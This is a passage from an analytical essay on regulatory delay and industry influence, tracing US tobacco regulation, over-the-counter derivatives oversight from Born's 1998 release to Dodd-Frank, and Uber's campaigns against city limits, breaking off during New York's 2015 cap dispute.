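The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 required a milder warning on packs, "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", and none in advertisements. It also barred federal agencies, states and cities from requiring any other health warning on packs or, until July 1969, in advertisements for properly labeled cigarettes. The bar went further than ordinary preemption because it also applied to federal agencies.

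The industry had wanted Congress to take over from the FTC. Its lobbyist, Earle Clements, reasoned that elected legislators would be easier to persuade than the FTC's appointed members, according to EBSCO's account of the act. His main opponent, Senator Maurine Neuberger, wanted strict warnings on packs and in advertisements, and suggested banning cigarette advertising from radio and television. A New York Times editorial, quoted by the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, called the result "a shocking piece of special-interest legislation". The historian Allan Brandt told Friedman for History.com that the rules were very weak, but also a sign that American politics could regulate a powerful industry at all.

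Industry power explains some parts of the outcome better than others. Between April 1963 and January 1965, members of Congress introduced four bills to put smoking products under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and all four failed. The health secretary, Anthony Celebrezze, opposed the idea because it might have outlawed cigarettes, which he thought the public would no more accept than it had accepted Prohibition. Four in ten adults smoked, so he was probably right, and the bills' failure is therefore weak evidence of the industry's influence.

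The bar on further warnings is much stronger evidence. A blunter warning on packs or in magazines would have taken nothing away from smokers, and it is hard to see who besides the industry and its advertising partners wanted to forbid one. The bar also had lasting effects. Warnings did not appear in advertisements until 1972, when the FTC reached agreements with the companies, and packs did not name lung cancer until after Congress changed the label again in 1984. The FTC had been ready to require both in 1964.

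When the 1965 restrictions were about to expire, the Federal Communications Commission proposed banning cigarette commercials from radio and television, and the FTC proposed a stronger warning. Congress again took over, but this time the industry suffered a substantial loss, because the 1969 act banned the commercials and strengthened the label. But the act also made the bar on other package warnings permanent, stopped states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds, and forbade the FTC to act on its proposal before July 1971.

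### The exemptions of the 1970s

Congress then wrote three broad safety laws that could have covered cigarettes, but left tobacco out of all of them. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 deals with addictive drugs, the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 with dangerous goods, and the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 with harmful chemicals. The drug law exemption is weaker evidence of industry influence than the others, because that law also exempted alcohol and few people wanted to treat smokers like heroin users. But Congress could have given a product safety agency some say over how companies made cigarettes without banning them.

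The new Consumer Product Safety Commission nearly came to regulate cigarettes by accident. Congress had made it responsible for an older law on hazardous substances that had no tobacco exemption. The American Public Health Association and Senator Frank Moss asked the commission to regulate cigarettes that yielded more than 21 milligrams of tar. The commission replied that it had no authority to do so. A federal court disagreed in 1975 and ordered it to reconsider. Before the commission could act, Congress removed its authority over tobacco in a 1976 law.

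This matters for Rinehart's argument that a government can safely wait because its agencies already have tools. Cigarette regulators had tools in 1964, 1969 and 1975, and Congress intervened each time a regulator was about to use one. An industry with enough allies in the legislature can have an agency's existing authority taken away, and the agency alerts those allies when it tries to use that authority.

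State legislatures also barred local governments from passing tobacco rules stricter than the state's own. By the end of 1999, 17 states did so for indoor smoking, up from seven in 1990, and 22 did so for youth access to tobacco, up from one. Tobacco companies sought these laws because they were losing to local campaigners and found a few dozen state legislatures easier to influence than thousands of town councils.

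### How the Supreme Court read the record

In August 1996 the FDA claimed authority over ordinary cigarettes for the first time, without a new law from Congress. It issued a rule to stop children from starting to smoke, since 82% of adult smokers had tried their first cigarette before turning 18. The rule set a national minimum age for buying cigarettes, restricted vending machines and free samples, and limited advertising.

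For decades the FDA had told Congress that the agency had no power over cigarettes unless the seller made medical claims for them. It now claimed that power under a 1938 law covering drugs and devices "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The agency argued that nicotine was such a drug and that a cigarette was a device for delivering it. Manufacturers, retailers and advertisers sued. A trial court upheld the sales and labeling rules but rejected the limits on advertising. An appeals court then rejected all the rules, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court upheld that decision by five votes to four.

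Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's majority opinion begins with the 1938 law, which requires any drug or device that the FDA leaves on the market to be safe for its intended use. The FDA had itself documented that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, so it could not call cigarettes safe. O'Connor reasoned that if the FDA had authority over cigarettes, it would have to ban them, but Congress had made clear that it wanted them to stay on sale. The FDA replied that a ban would also be dangerous, because of withdrawal and a black market. The majority held that the law did not allow the FDA to weigh the dangers of a ban against those of leaving cigarettes on sale. The rather perverse result was that better proof of harm weakened the FDA's claim to regulate, whereas the previous section suggested that such proof should raise the chance that a government can act.

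In the second half of its argument, the majority relied on six laws on tobacco and health that Congress had passed since 1965, knowing each time that the FDA said it lacked authority. The majority concluded that by passing them, Congress had ratified the FDA's view and built a separate system in which the agency had no part.

O'Connor's opinion relied on the laws Congress had passed and expressly not on its failure to pass others, although people sometimes summarize the case by saying that decades of inaction became a legal barrier. She treated the small label required in 1965, the bar on other labels, and a few later additions as evidence that Congress wanted no agency to do more. This seriously complicates the argument for an early, modest rule as insurance against entrenchment. Such a rule can leave room for later regulation, but it can also persuade a court that the legislature has finished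 with the subject. The outcome may depend on whether the law includes a sentence about what agencies may still do.

Finally, O'Connor argued that Congress would not have delegated a decision of such "economic and political significance" to an agency in vague language. Tobacco was a significant part of the American economy, so the FDA needed clearer authority than it might have needed to regulate a minor product. The industry's size therefore gave it a legal advantage, separate from any influence it gained through lobbying or political contributions. The Supreme Court has since developed this reasoning into the "major questions doctrine", which makes it harder for US agencies to apply old statutes to any industry that has become important.

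Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent, published on FindLaw, disputes the historical argument. Congress had failed to give the FDA authority over tobacco, but after 1995 it also failed to pass several bills that would have taken that authority away, and in 1997 it stated that a new FDA law should not affect the question. Breyer wrote that this history showed only that Congress lacked the votes to decide either way. He also wrote that the agency had changed its position because evidence that the companies knew and intended nicotine's effects had become available only in the early 1990s.

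Breyer's account of Congress seems right, and it makes the case more worrying for anyone who would wait to regulate. When legislators are deadlocked, the side that benefits from the default wins. Because the companies won in court, the FDA's supporters needed a new law. If one justice had switched sides, the companies would have needed one to escape the FDA, and they might well have failed to get it. The ruling left Congress free to regulate cigarettes itself but closed the easier route through an agency.

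### Did contributions buy votes?

Industry money is the obvious explanation for Congress's record, and researchers have tried to test it. Testing it is difficult because a company may give money to change a legislator's mind or to help one who already agrees with it. An internal Philip Morris document from 1996 listed both reasons for giving.

In 1998 the Senate debated a broad tobacco bill sponsored by John McCain. CancerNetwork's *Tobacco Contributions Are Linked to Votes Against Tobacco Bill* describes an analysis by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, of eight votes on the bill. The 43 senators least favorable to strong legislation had received an average of $34,083 from the industry since 1987, compared with $8,108 for the 50 most favorable. This difference doesn't show that the money changed votes, because the industry could have given more to senators who already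 opposed strong legislation.

In *Are tobacco industry campaign contributions influencing state legislative behavior?*, Monardi and Glantz (1998) jointly estimated two equations, one predicting a state legislator's position on tobacco from contributions and the other predicting contributions from the position. People who worked on tobacco policy in each state scored the legislators. Monardi and Glantz found significant effects in both directions, even after controlling for party, majority status and leadership posts. In California, the link between money and position also held after controlling for constituents' attitudes and legislators' personal characteristics. In Ohio, however, they found no significant relationship between contributions and behavior.

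This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the method needs a variable that affects contributions without directly affecting policy positions, and such variables are rare in politics. The scores could also be biased, because an informant who knows that a legislator takes tobacco money may score him more harshly for it.

*Where there's smoke there's money* (Luke and Krauss, 2004) examined the votes of 527 members of Congress on 49 tobacco-related bills from 1997 to 2000. Members had received an average of $12,956 from tobacco political action committees since 1993. After controls for party, state and tobacco farming, each additional $10,000 was associated with a 9.8% higher likelihood of a pro-tobacco vote among Democrats and a 3.5% higher likelihood among Republicans.

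The association between contributions and votes is probably not all causal, because Luke and Krauss added up contributions through 2000 and some of the money arrived after the votes it is supposed to explain. Even if it were all causal, an average contribution would raise the likelihood of voting with the industry by about 13% for a Democrat and 4.5% for a Republican. Party matters far more, since Republicans voted with the industry 73% of the time and Democrats 23%.

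Wright (2004), in *Campaign Contributions and Congressional Voting on Tobacco Policy, 1980–2000*, concluded instead from two decades of votes that legislators' general views on business and regulation explained the industry's success better than its contributions did. Contributions had a sporadic and limited effect on taxes and regulation, and a clear effect only on farm issues. Members from tobacco-growing areas were usually too few even to protect the program that supported tobacco prices.

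If Wright is correct, the industry's main asset was a large group of politicians who would have opposed regulation anyway. The industry could still have been powerful, because floor votes don't show its influence on bills that die in committee, and contributions were the smaller part of its spending. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Industry Gave More Than $2.2 Million in Federal Political Contributions* (2004) counted $28 million in federal contributions since 1997, but $101 million spent on lobbying Congress since 1999. Still, the studies do not support the popular view that the industry simply bought its majorities.

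### How regulation became possible again

The breakthrough came in court, beginning in 1994 when Mississippi sued the cigarette companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Other states followed. The suits needed no new authority from Congress, and they forced the companies to hand over their files. More than 32 million pages eventually became public, and they showed that companies had understood nicotine's chemical effects while denying them in public. *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts* (Rotman, Ballweg and Gray, 2022) reports that a federal court drew on such documents in 2006 when it ruled that the companies had broken racketeering law and identified 145 separate acts.

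Smoking had been killing enormous numbers of people for decades without causing a crisis that changed votes, because the deaths came one at a time and long after the first cigarette. Proof that the industry had lied finally damaged its standing, some thirty years after the proof that smoking was harmful.

In 1997 the companies agreed to a national settlement under which they would have accepted some FDA regulation in exchange for limits on lawsuits, but it required legislation. Senator John McCain's bill grew out of the settlement, became tougher, and lost the companies' support. A filibuster killed it in June 1998, although 57 senators had indicated support, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Because 41 senators can block most bills, the industry did not need to persuade half the chamber.

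In November 1998, 46 states settled directly with the major cigarette companies. The Master Settlement Agreement required the companies to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to give up billboards, cartoon characters and most branded merchandise. It thus imposed by contract several of the advertising limits that the FDA had wanted in 1996. The agreement also gave the states a financial stake in the industry, since the payments rise and fall with cigarette sales and state budgets came to depend on them.

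The share of adults who smoked fell to about 21% by 2009, half its 1965 level. The industry's revenue held up much better. Americans spent $51.9 billion on tobacco in 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Tobacco Industry in Domestic and World Markets*, compared with $8 billion in 1964, or about $41 billion in 1997 dollars. The industry had lost customers and public sympathy but not revenue, which suggests that customers and sympathy had protected it more than the usual focus on spending implies.

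The last change was a split among the companies. Philip Morris, which sold about half of all American cigarettes, began supporting FDA regulation in the early 2000s, while its main rivals opposed it. Limits on advertising make it difficult for smaller brands to win customers from Marlboro, as the rivals pointed out. Philip Morris may also have hoped for a more predictable legal position. The companies could no longer oppose regulation together. Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report and nine years after the Supreme Court's ruling.

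### The 2009 Act and the 1996 rule

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), written shortly before the final vote, describes the bill as giving the FDA broad authority over how companies make and market tobacco products. Congress went well beyond what the FDA had attempted in 1996.

| | FDA rule of 1996 | Act of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The FDA's interpretation of a 1938 law | An explicit grant from Congress |
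| Sales | Minimum age of 18, identity checks, limits on vending machines and free samples | The same limits in substance, in force from 2010 |
| Advertising | Mostly black-and-white text, no brand sponsorship, no billboards near schools | Similar limits, but a court struck down the black-and-white requirement on free speech grounds |
| Contents | No limits | The FDA may set standards and lower nicotine, but not to zero |
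| Flavors | No limits | A ban on flavored cigarettes, except menthol |
| New products | No review | FDA review before sale |
| Complete ban | Not proposed | Congress forbids the FDA to impose one |

By this comparison, the late rule was stronger than the early one, so cigarettes don't fit the simple story in which delay leads to a weaker rule. The table slightly overstates the Act's advantage, though. The 1996 rule was only the FDA's first use of the authority it claimed, and if the Supreme Court had accepted that claim, the agency might have regulated the contents of cigarettes years before 2009. Delay also did harm that no later statute could undo, because many of the teenagers who started smoking in the meantime became addicted.

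### Menthol and nicotine limits up to 2026

The exception for menthol was an important concession. Menthol cools the throat and makes smoke less harsh, and menthol brands account for more than a third of US cigarette sales. Congress left the decision to the FDA, which did not propose a ban until 2022. The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026) reports that the agency received 175,000 comments, and that researchers at Rutgers University found 97% were form letters against the ban. Nearly half of the letters used the same language as campaigns by Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, or Reynolds American. After missing two deadlines, the Biden administration postponed the ban indefinitely in April 2024, citing the volume of comments. The Trump administration withdrew the proposal in 2025.

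The letters may have been more of an excuse than a cause. A regulatory scholar told the outlet that agencies usually ignore mass mailings. By 2024 Biden was seeking reelection and needed Black voters, and about 80% of Black smokers use menthols. Civil rights and police groups had warned of biased policing, and some of them had taken tobacco money, though it is difficult to say how much of their opposition the industry paid for. The episode shows that a ban can fail even after Congress has granted the power to impose it. The FDA had held clear authority over menthol for thirteen years when it proposed this one.

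Nicotine limits could matter more, since a cigarette with very little nicotine would be much less addictive. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the FDA proposed a maximum of 0.7 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco, a small fraction of the usual amount. As of late 2026, no such limit is in force.

The FDA has also been loosening its control of newer products. Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice (2026), in *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up*, report that its new policy on vapes and nicotine pouches could bring hundreds more to market. In August 2026 an appeals court overturned FDA decisions blocking more than 1.2 million flavored vaping products, holding that the agency had unlawfully imposed what amounted to a ban (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*). The following month the FDA (2026) announced that it was reviewing its rule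 on applications for new tobacco products, citing recent court decisions and a lawsuit in Texas. Looser rules for vapes may help some smokers give up cigarettes, which are far more dangerous, so they are not necessarily bad for public health. Adult smoking had already fallen to 11.5% by 2021, and most of that decline happened without the powers that Congress granted the FDA in 2009.

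## Over-the-counter derivatives, 1998 to the aftermath of the financial crisis

Over-the-counter derivatives were a young business in 1998, whereas tobacco was an old industry when regulators first tried to control it. Congress took away a regulator's authority over most of these derivatives before the regulator had proposed any new rules.

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or a share price. Some derivatives trade on public exchanges, while over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives are private contracts between two parties. For example, a company with a variable-rate loan of $100 million might agree to pay a bank a fixed 5% on $100 million and receive the variable rate in return, which protects it if rates rise. This is an interest rate swap, and the $100 million is its notional value. The parties use that sum only to calculate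 the payments, so notional totals greatly exceed the money at risk.

The notional value of OTC derivatives worldwide was $80 trillion at the end of 1998, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the 2008 crisis, used the same BIS series and reported totals of $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 and $672.6 trillion in June 2008. Between those two dates, the contracts' gross market value, or the cost of replacing them at current prices, rose from $3.2 trillion to $20.3 trillion.

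Going by Callander's list, this business should have had little political power. It employed few voters, most of them in New York, and hardly anyone outside finance had heard of it. But it did have money, and it had two advantages that are not on his list: officials relied on its expertise, and it could move to London.

### The CFTC's questions

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency that oversees futures exchanges, exempted most swaps from its rules in 1993. The exemption covered only contracts that sophisticated parties negotiated individually, and the agency kept its power to punish fraud and manipulation. By 1998 many swaps had become fairly standardized, and new kinds of customers were buying them.

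That May the CFTC, under its chair Brooksley Born, published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a concept release, in which an agency asks for comments before deciding whether to propose anything. The CFTC asked whether dealers should have to register, hold a minimum of capital, keep records and report to regulators. It also asked whether to allow clearinghouses, which stand between the two parties to a contract and absorb the loss if one defaults. It said it was open to loosening its rules as well as tightening them, and that any new restriction would apply only to future contracts.

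By 1998, there was already credible evidence of harm to customers. Born (1998) told senators in *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission* that government auditors had found 360 substantial losses by derivatives users, more than half of them involving complaints about how dealers had sold the contracts. Merrill Lynch had just agreed to pay $400 million to Orange County, California, which had gone bankrupt after losses on derivatives.

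There was much less evidence of danger to the whole financial system. Born quoted a warning from Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, that the market had grown in good times and that nobody would know how vulnerable it was until something tested it. The test came in September 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with less than $5 billion in capital and more than $1 trillion in notional derivatives, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York organized a $3.6 billion rescue by 14 financial firms. After that, officials had good reason to worry about the financial system as well as unhappy customers.

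### From a temporary freeze to a permanent bar

On the day the CFTC published its release, Greenspan, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said they had "grave concerns" about it. Within a month they sent Congress a bill to stop the CFTC from making new rules on swaps.

Their main argument was about legal certainty. In *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, Summers explained that federal law required futures contracts to trade on exchanges. If swaps counted as futures, some would be illegal, because the CFTC had no power to exempt futures based on individual shares. The losing party might then refuse to pay. Summers argued that the CFTC had implied that swaps might be futures merely by asking how to regulate them. He also warned that business was starting to move abroad,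 though his evidence was a few anecdotes.

Born replied that the release had not changed the legal status of any contract, and that officials from the three other agencies could not cite any disruption when a House committee asked. She also warned that their bill would leave part of the market with no regulator able to act in an emergency. In July she promised not to propose new rules before Congress reconvened in 1999. Congress imposed a freeze anyway in October 1998, weeks after the hedge fund's rescue. The freeze lasted until the end of March 1999, and Born left office that year.

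The four agencies' heads then studied the market together. Born's successor, William Rainer, and the other three signed the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' report, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999). They unanimously recommended excluding most financial swaps between sophisticated parties from the Act, which the CFTC enforces. They saw "no compelling evidence" of problems that would justify regulating such swaps under the Act, and thought dealers' caution about whom they traded with was the main protection against a wider crisis. They did want regulators to oversee clearinghouses.

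The group's reasoning was partly a real options argument, although the group did not call it that. It wrote that electronic trading of derivatives was so new that rules designed in advance might be entirely inappropriate, but that regulation might become necessary later and it would keep watching. Williams (1999) noted in an internal White House memo, *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives*, that the group had left open who would regulate the market if the need arose.

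The same group had been more careful in 1994, when it assured Congress that the CFTC's authority to put new conditions on its exemptions "can always be drawn upon". Congress removed most of that authority in 2000.

The House approved a version of the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in October 2000 by 377 votes to 4. Congress passed the final text on December 15 as part of a large spending bill, and President Clinton signed it six days later. The Act placed most financial OTC derivatives outside the CFTC's jurisdiction and limited the SEC largely to pursuing fraud, manipulation and insider trading in swaps based on securities. It also barred states from applying their gambling and bucket-shop laws to these contracts. Bucket shops were businesses that took bets on prices without buying anything.

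Swaps did need legal certainty, but providing it did not require Congress to go this far. The Working Group had separately recommended that nobody be able to get out of a swap merely because it failed to meet the terms of an exemption. Congress could have enacted that protection, along with a clause making share-based swaps legal, to protect existing contracts while letting the CFTC write rules for future ones. Dealers would still have faced uncertainty about those rules, as firms in most industries do.

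### Lobbying, belief and rivalry

Congress removed the authority instead of leaving it unused, as the industry wanted. The Securities Industry Association's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998) was one of several letters that opposed Born's initiative. Michael Greenberger, who directed the CFTC's trading and markets division, recalls that Summers called Born to say that thirteen bankers were in his office predicting a financial crisis if she went ahead.

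The best evidence of industry power comes from Rubin. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had not opposed regulating derivatives and had personally agreed with Born's views, but that "very strongly held views in the financial services industry" made regulation impossible. This account suited Rubin, who was speaking after the crisis, but notes from an April 1998 meeting also suggest that he did not disagree with Born on the substance. The notes are described in POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, which draws on papers from the Clinton Library.

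The Working Group had advised against excluding commodities in limited supply, because traders can corner them, and wanted the CFTC to decide on any exemptions. In the Act, Congress nevertheless exempted much energy trading from the agency's oversight, as the energy company Enron had lobbied it to do. The officials' faith in markets can't explain this provision, since they had recommended something else. Congress narrowed the exemption in 2008, years after Enron collapsed.

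However, lobbying does not explain everything. Greenspan opposed regulation so consistently that he declined to endorse even the Working Group's modest proposal for regulators to collect more information from dealers' affiliates. Williams's memo to a White House colleague gave the same reasons for the policy that officials gave in public. The political scientist Erin Lockwood argues in *From bombs to boons* that during the 1990s officials stopped seeing derivatives as a source of danger and came to see them as a way of managing it. Pickel (2005), speaking for the main derivatives trade association, pointed out that four congressional committees had considered the Act and that the heads of all four agencies had supported it.

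Rivalry between agencies was also a factor. According to Born, officials from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC testified in June 1998 that Congress should divide the CFTC's authority over OTC derivatives among their own agencies. Their bill would have paused rulemaking only at the CFTC, leaving the SEC free to finish its own rules for derivatives dealers.

In *Wall Street, Capitol Hill, and K Street* (2014), the economists Deniz Igan and Prachi Mishra matched votes on financial bills from 1999 to 2006 to the financial industry's lobbying, campaign contributions and personal connections to legislators. They looked at whether the same legislator changed position between similar bills, which largely removes the effect of fixed ideology. Legislators were more likely to switch toward deregulation when the industry spent more on lobbying and when its lobbyists had connections to them.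 Lobbying seemed to work better when firms hired a legislator's former staff.

This design partly addresses the main weakness of the tobacco studies, which is that companies may have given money to politicians who already agreed with them. Some of the problem remains because lobbyists might concentrate on legislators who are already wavering. The design is also little help in studying the 2000 Act, because a vote of 377 to 4 leaves almost no disagreement to explain.

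The financial sector spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying from 1999 to 2008 and gave more than $1 billion in campaign contributions, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Most of this money was spent after the derivatives Act and concerned other subjects. Levitt told the commission that when word of a proposed SEC rule got out, lobbyists would complain to members of Congress, who would then "harass" the agency with letters and requests to testify. An agency might drop a rule under such pressure without any vote.

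On balance, sincere belief probably explains why Greenspan and Summers opposed Born, while industry power explains why Rubin did not act on his doubts and why the Act went further than the officials had asked. Growth also helped the industry without any lobbying, because a larger market was more frightening to disturb. Summers described the market as vast and essential to the economy, and argued that even small regulatory changes therefore needed great care.

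### AIG and the argument over causes

Credit default swaps were the derivatives that did the most damage in 2008. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to cover the loss if a bond or loan defaults. The insurer AIG had sold swaps on $79 billion of mortgage-related securities, and no regulator had required it to set aside reserves against them. As the securities lost value, buyers demanded collateral that AIG could not provide, and the federal government eventually committed more than $180 billion to keep its failure from spreading.

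The commission's majority called the 2000 Act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". They argued that credit default swaps had encouraged risky mortgage lending by making mortgage securities look safe. The swaps also let investors place many bets on the same mortgages, which multiplied the losses. When the panic came, nobody knew which firms owed each other money.

Four of the ten commissioners disagreed with the majority's report. In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas accepted that ineffective regulation partly caused AIG's failure, but denied that derivatives unrelated to credit had contributed meaningfully to the crisis. They also asked how the industry's influence in Washington could explain bank failures in Britain, Germany, Spain and seven other European countries, some of which had stricter rules. The fourth dissenter,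 Peter Wallison, blamed US housing policy.

The European comparison is a good objection to any account that relies on American lobbying alone. It fits the view that regulators in many countries shared mistaken beliefs. Gary Gensler, who worked at the Treasury when Congress passed the 2000 Act and later chaired the CFTC, noted that European regulators had also thought sophisticated traders needed less protection. But the comparison does not show that American derivatives rules were unimportant, because AIG could have brought down other firms regardless of what caused the failures in Europe.

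Another objection is that the government still had plenty of power after 2000. *Fixing the Dodd–Frank Derivatives Mess* (Michel 2015), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls the idea that swaps were unregulated demonstrably false. For example, banking regulators supervised the banks that dealt in them. The commission's majority partly agreed, concluding that regulators had "ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". Regulators might therefore not have used the powers they lost either.

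It is hard to say what Born's initiative would have prevented. Credit default swaps were a tiny part of the market in 1998. Their notional value was still below $1 trillion at the end of 2001, according to an industry survey, and reached about $58 trillion by the end of 2007. The CFTC had not proposed that sellers hold reserves, and the SEC might have challenged the CFTC's authority over swaps tied to bonds. The 2000 decision accounts for only part of the crisis's enormous cost, and how large a part is unknown.

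The stronger criticism of the Act is that it made waiting less useful. It removed authority that the CFTC could have used to make dealers keep records and report their trades, so the government lost much of its ability to act later and learned little while it waited. In August 2008, a month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts had created.

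### What Congress required in 2010

The crisis made regulation possible by changing officials' views as well as what voters would accept. Greenspan conceded to the commission that credit default swaps "did create problems", and Summers said the rules for derivatives were clearly inadequate by 2008. The industry also needed public money, which weakened its claim that private discipline was enough. The Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* adds that the market depended on about a dozen major dealers, so the failure of one could have threatened the rest.

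President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, twelve years after the concept release and 22 months after the rescue of AIG. Title VII repealed the main exclusions of the 2000 Act and divided authority over swaps between the CFTC and the SEC. The new requirements closely match the subjects Born had raised.

| Subject | CFTC's release, 1998 | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing | Asked whether to permit it | Required for standardized swaps that regulators designate |
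| Trading | Asked whether to permit shared trading platforms | Required on an exchange or similar platform for most swaps that must be cleared |
| Dealers | Asked about registration and capital | Required registration, capital and standards of conduct |
| Uncleared swaps | Asked about ways of securing payment | Required dealers to collect collateral, with exceptions |
| Reporting | Asked whether more was needed | Required reporting of all swaps to data repositories |

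The CFTC had proposed no rules in 1998, so the law passed after the crisis was much stronger than anything the agency had put forward. It was probably also better informed, because regulators had seen from AIG why a seller of protection needs collateral. The law included concessions, such as an exemption from clearing for companies that use swaps to reduce ordinary business risks. Clearing also concentrates risk in the clearinghouse, a danger the CFTC had pointed out in 1998.

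### After the crisis had passed

The legal scholar John Coffee predicted in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that such reforms would weaken. Like Callander, he starts from Mancur Olson's work on interest groups, and he expects that in normal times a few banks will defeat unorganized investors and taxpayers. A crisis makes the public angry enough for ambitious politicians to organize these groups, and Congress passes a strong law. Then the markets recover, the public loses interest, and the banks keep lobbying while agencies write the detailed rules. Coffee calls this rise and fall in regulation a "regulatory sine curve".

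Coffee was answering critics who consider laws written in a crisis hasty and badly designed. Some of them want such laws to expire automatically unless Congress renews them. Coffee accepts that the laws have flaws but argues that Congress rarely passes serious financial reform at any other time. If he is right, an expiry date would require reformers to win again when they are weakest. The critics' concern about quality remains, but laws written in calmer times aren't necessarily better. Congress spent two years on the derivatives law of 2000, during a boom, and that law was worse than the crisis laws they criticize.

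Much of what happened next fits Coffee's prediction. Dodd-Frank gave regulators about a year to write most of the derivatives rules, and they missed the deadline. Mandatory clearing began only in 2013. The SEC's registration system for dealers took effect in 2021, and the last stage of the collateral rules followed in 2022. In 2012 a court struck down limits on the size of traders' positions, and the CFTC did not adopt a replacement until 2020. In 2018 the CFTC also dropped a planned change that would have required more firms to register as dealers.

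The clearest retreat came in December 2014, when Congress used another large spending bill to repeal most of a provision that would have made banks move some of their riskier swaps out of the units that benefit from federal deposit insurance. The New York Times had reported in 2013 that Citigroup's recommendations accounted for more than 70 of the 85 lines in an earlier House version of the repeal.

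But the main requirements survived. When the first Trump administration's Treasury reviewed them in 2017, it proposed adjustments rather than repeal. One likely reason is that the rules had acquired defenders, as Coate and Morris's model would predict. Clearinghouses earn fees from mandatory clearing, and banks had already paid for compliance systems.

By mid-2025 the notional value of OTC derivatives had reached $846 trillion, according to the BIS, well above its pre-crisis peak. That total is a poor guide to how dangerous the market is, because clearinghouses now guarantee about three-quarters of interest rate derivatives, by far the largest category. The CFTC looks weaker, though. It began 2026 with one commissioner instead of the usual five, while Congress was considering giving it new duties over digital assets.

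In court cases in 2025 and 2026, companies that let customers bet on elections and sports also made unexpected use of Dodd-Frank's broad definition of a swap. They argued that their contracts are swaps under the CFTC's exclusive authority, and that states therefore cannot apply gambling laws to them.

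## Uber and city limits on ride-hailing

Unlike derivatives dealers, who had money and expertise but almost no public following, Uber deliberately built one. When it launched its ride-hailing app in San Francisco in 2010, most large American cities already set taxi fares and often capped the number of taxi permits, called medallions in New York. Many cities could therefore have stopped Uber by enforcing their existing laws.

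### Launching before the law is settled

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) defines the term as building a business whose plan depends heavily on getting the law changed. A regulatory entrepreneur starts a business that may be illegal and expects to change the law later, whereas most companies lobby to protect a business that is already legal.

Uber first entered the market on a generous reading of the rules, and reportedly ignored an order to stop from regulators in San Francisco. It then grew as fast as possible, even at a loss. It sometimes paid part of passengers' fares to keep prices low, which gained it riders who would complain if a politician took the service away.

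Finally, the company asks those riders to help it oppose restrictions. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to shut down, the company sent its users the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds of them wrote to him. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers. In Illinois, a petition against a restrictive bill gained 25,000 signatures in its first hour, and the governor vetoed the bill. Barry and Pollman think the method suits businesses that can add users cheaply, contact them often and find out which legislator represents them.

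Politicians hold back from regulating a platform for fear of angering consumers who depend on it. Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, call this influence platform power, which differs from lobbying and from threats to move jobs elsewhere. Coate and Morris assumed that citizens don't lobby because organizing takes each of them too much effort. An app removes most of that effort, but the company chooses the cause. AI companies might be able to organize their users in the same way.

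Culpepper and Thelen point out that cities have regulated the home-rental company Airbnb more strictly than Uber, partly because Airbnb's guests vote elsewhere. They expect consumer support for a company to fail when an issue sets users against it, or when people think as citizens rather than as consumers. In Denmark, unions and taxi companies argued that Uber's drivers were evading the taxes that pay for the welfare state. The unions' satirical videos got 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber withdrew in 2017.

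### New York drops a cap in 2015

In New York City, the Taxi and Limousine Commission, which also regulates yellow taxis, licensed Uber's drivers and cars. The dispute there was over how many cars the city should allow. In the summer of 2015, Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting large ride-hailing companies to 1% growth during a year-long traffic study. The commission counted about 20,000 Uber cars among the city's 60,000 for-hire vehicles, according to Fortune (2015), though other counts of ride-hailing cars ranged from 15,000 to 25,000. Investors valued Uber at more than $40 billion.

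Uber responded with a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign and free rides to a protest at City Hall. It added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed riders a 25-minute wait and directed them to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and Governor Andrew Cuomo sided with the company. *New York City strikes Uber deal* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reports that the city accepted a four-month study with no cap on the eve of the council's vote. Council staff said the bill would have passed.

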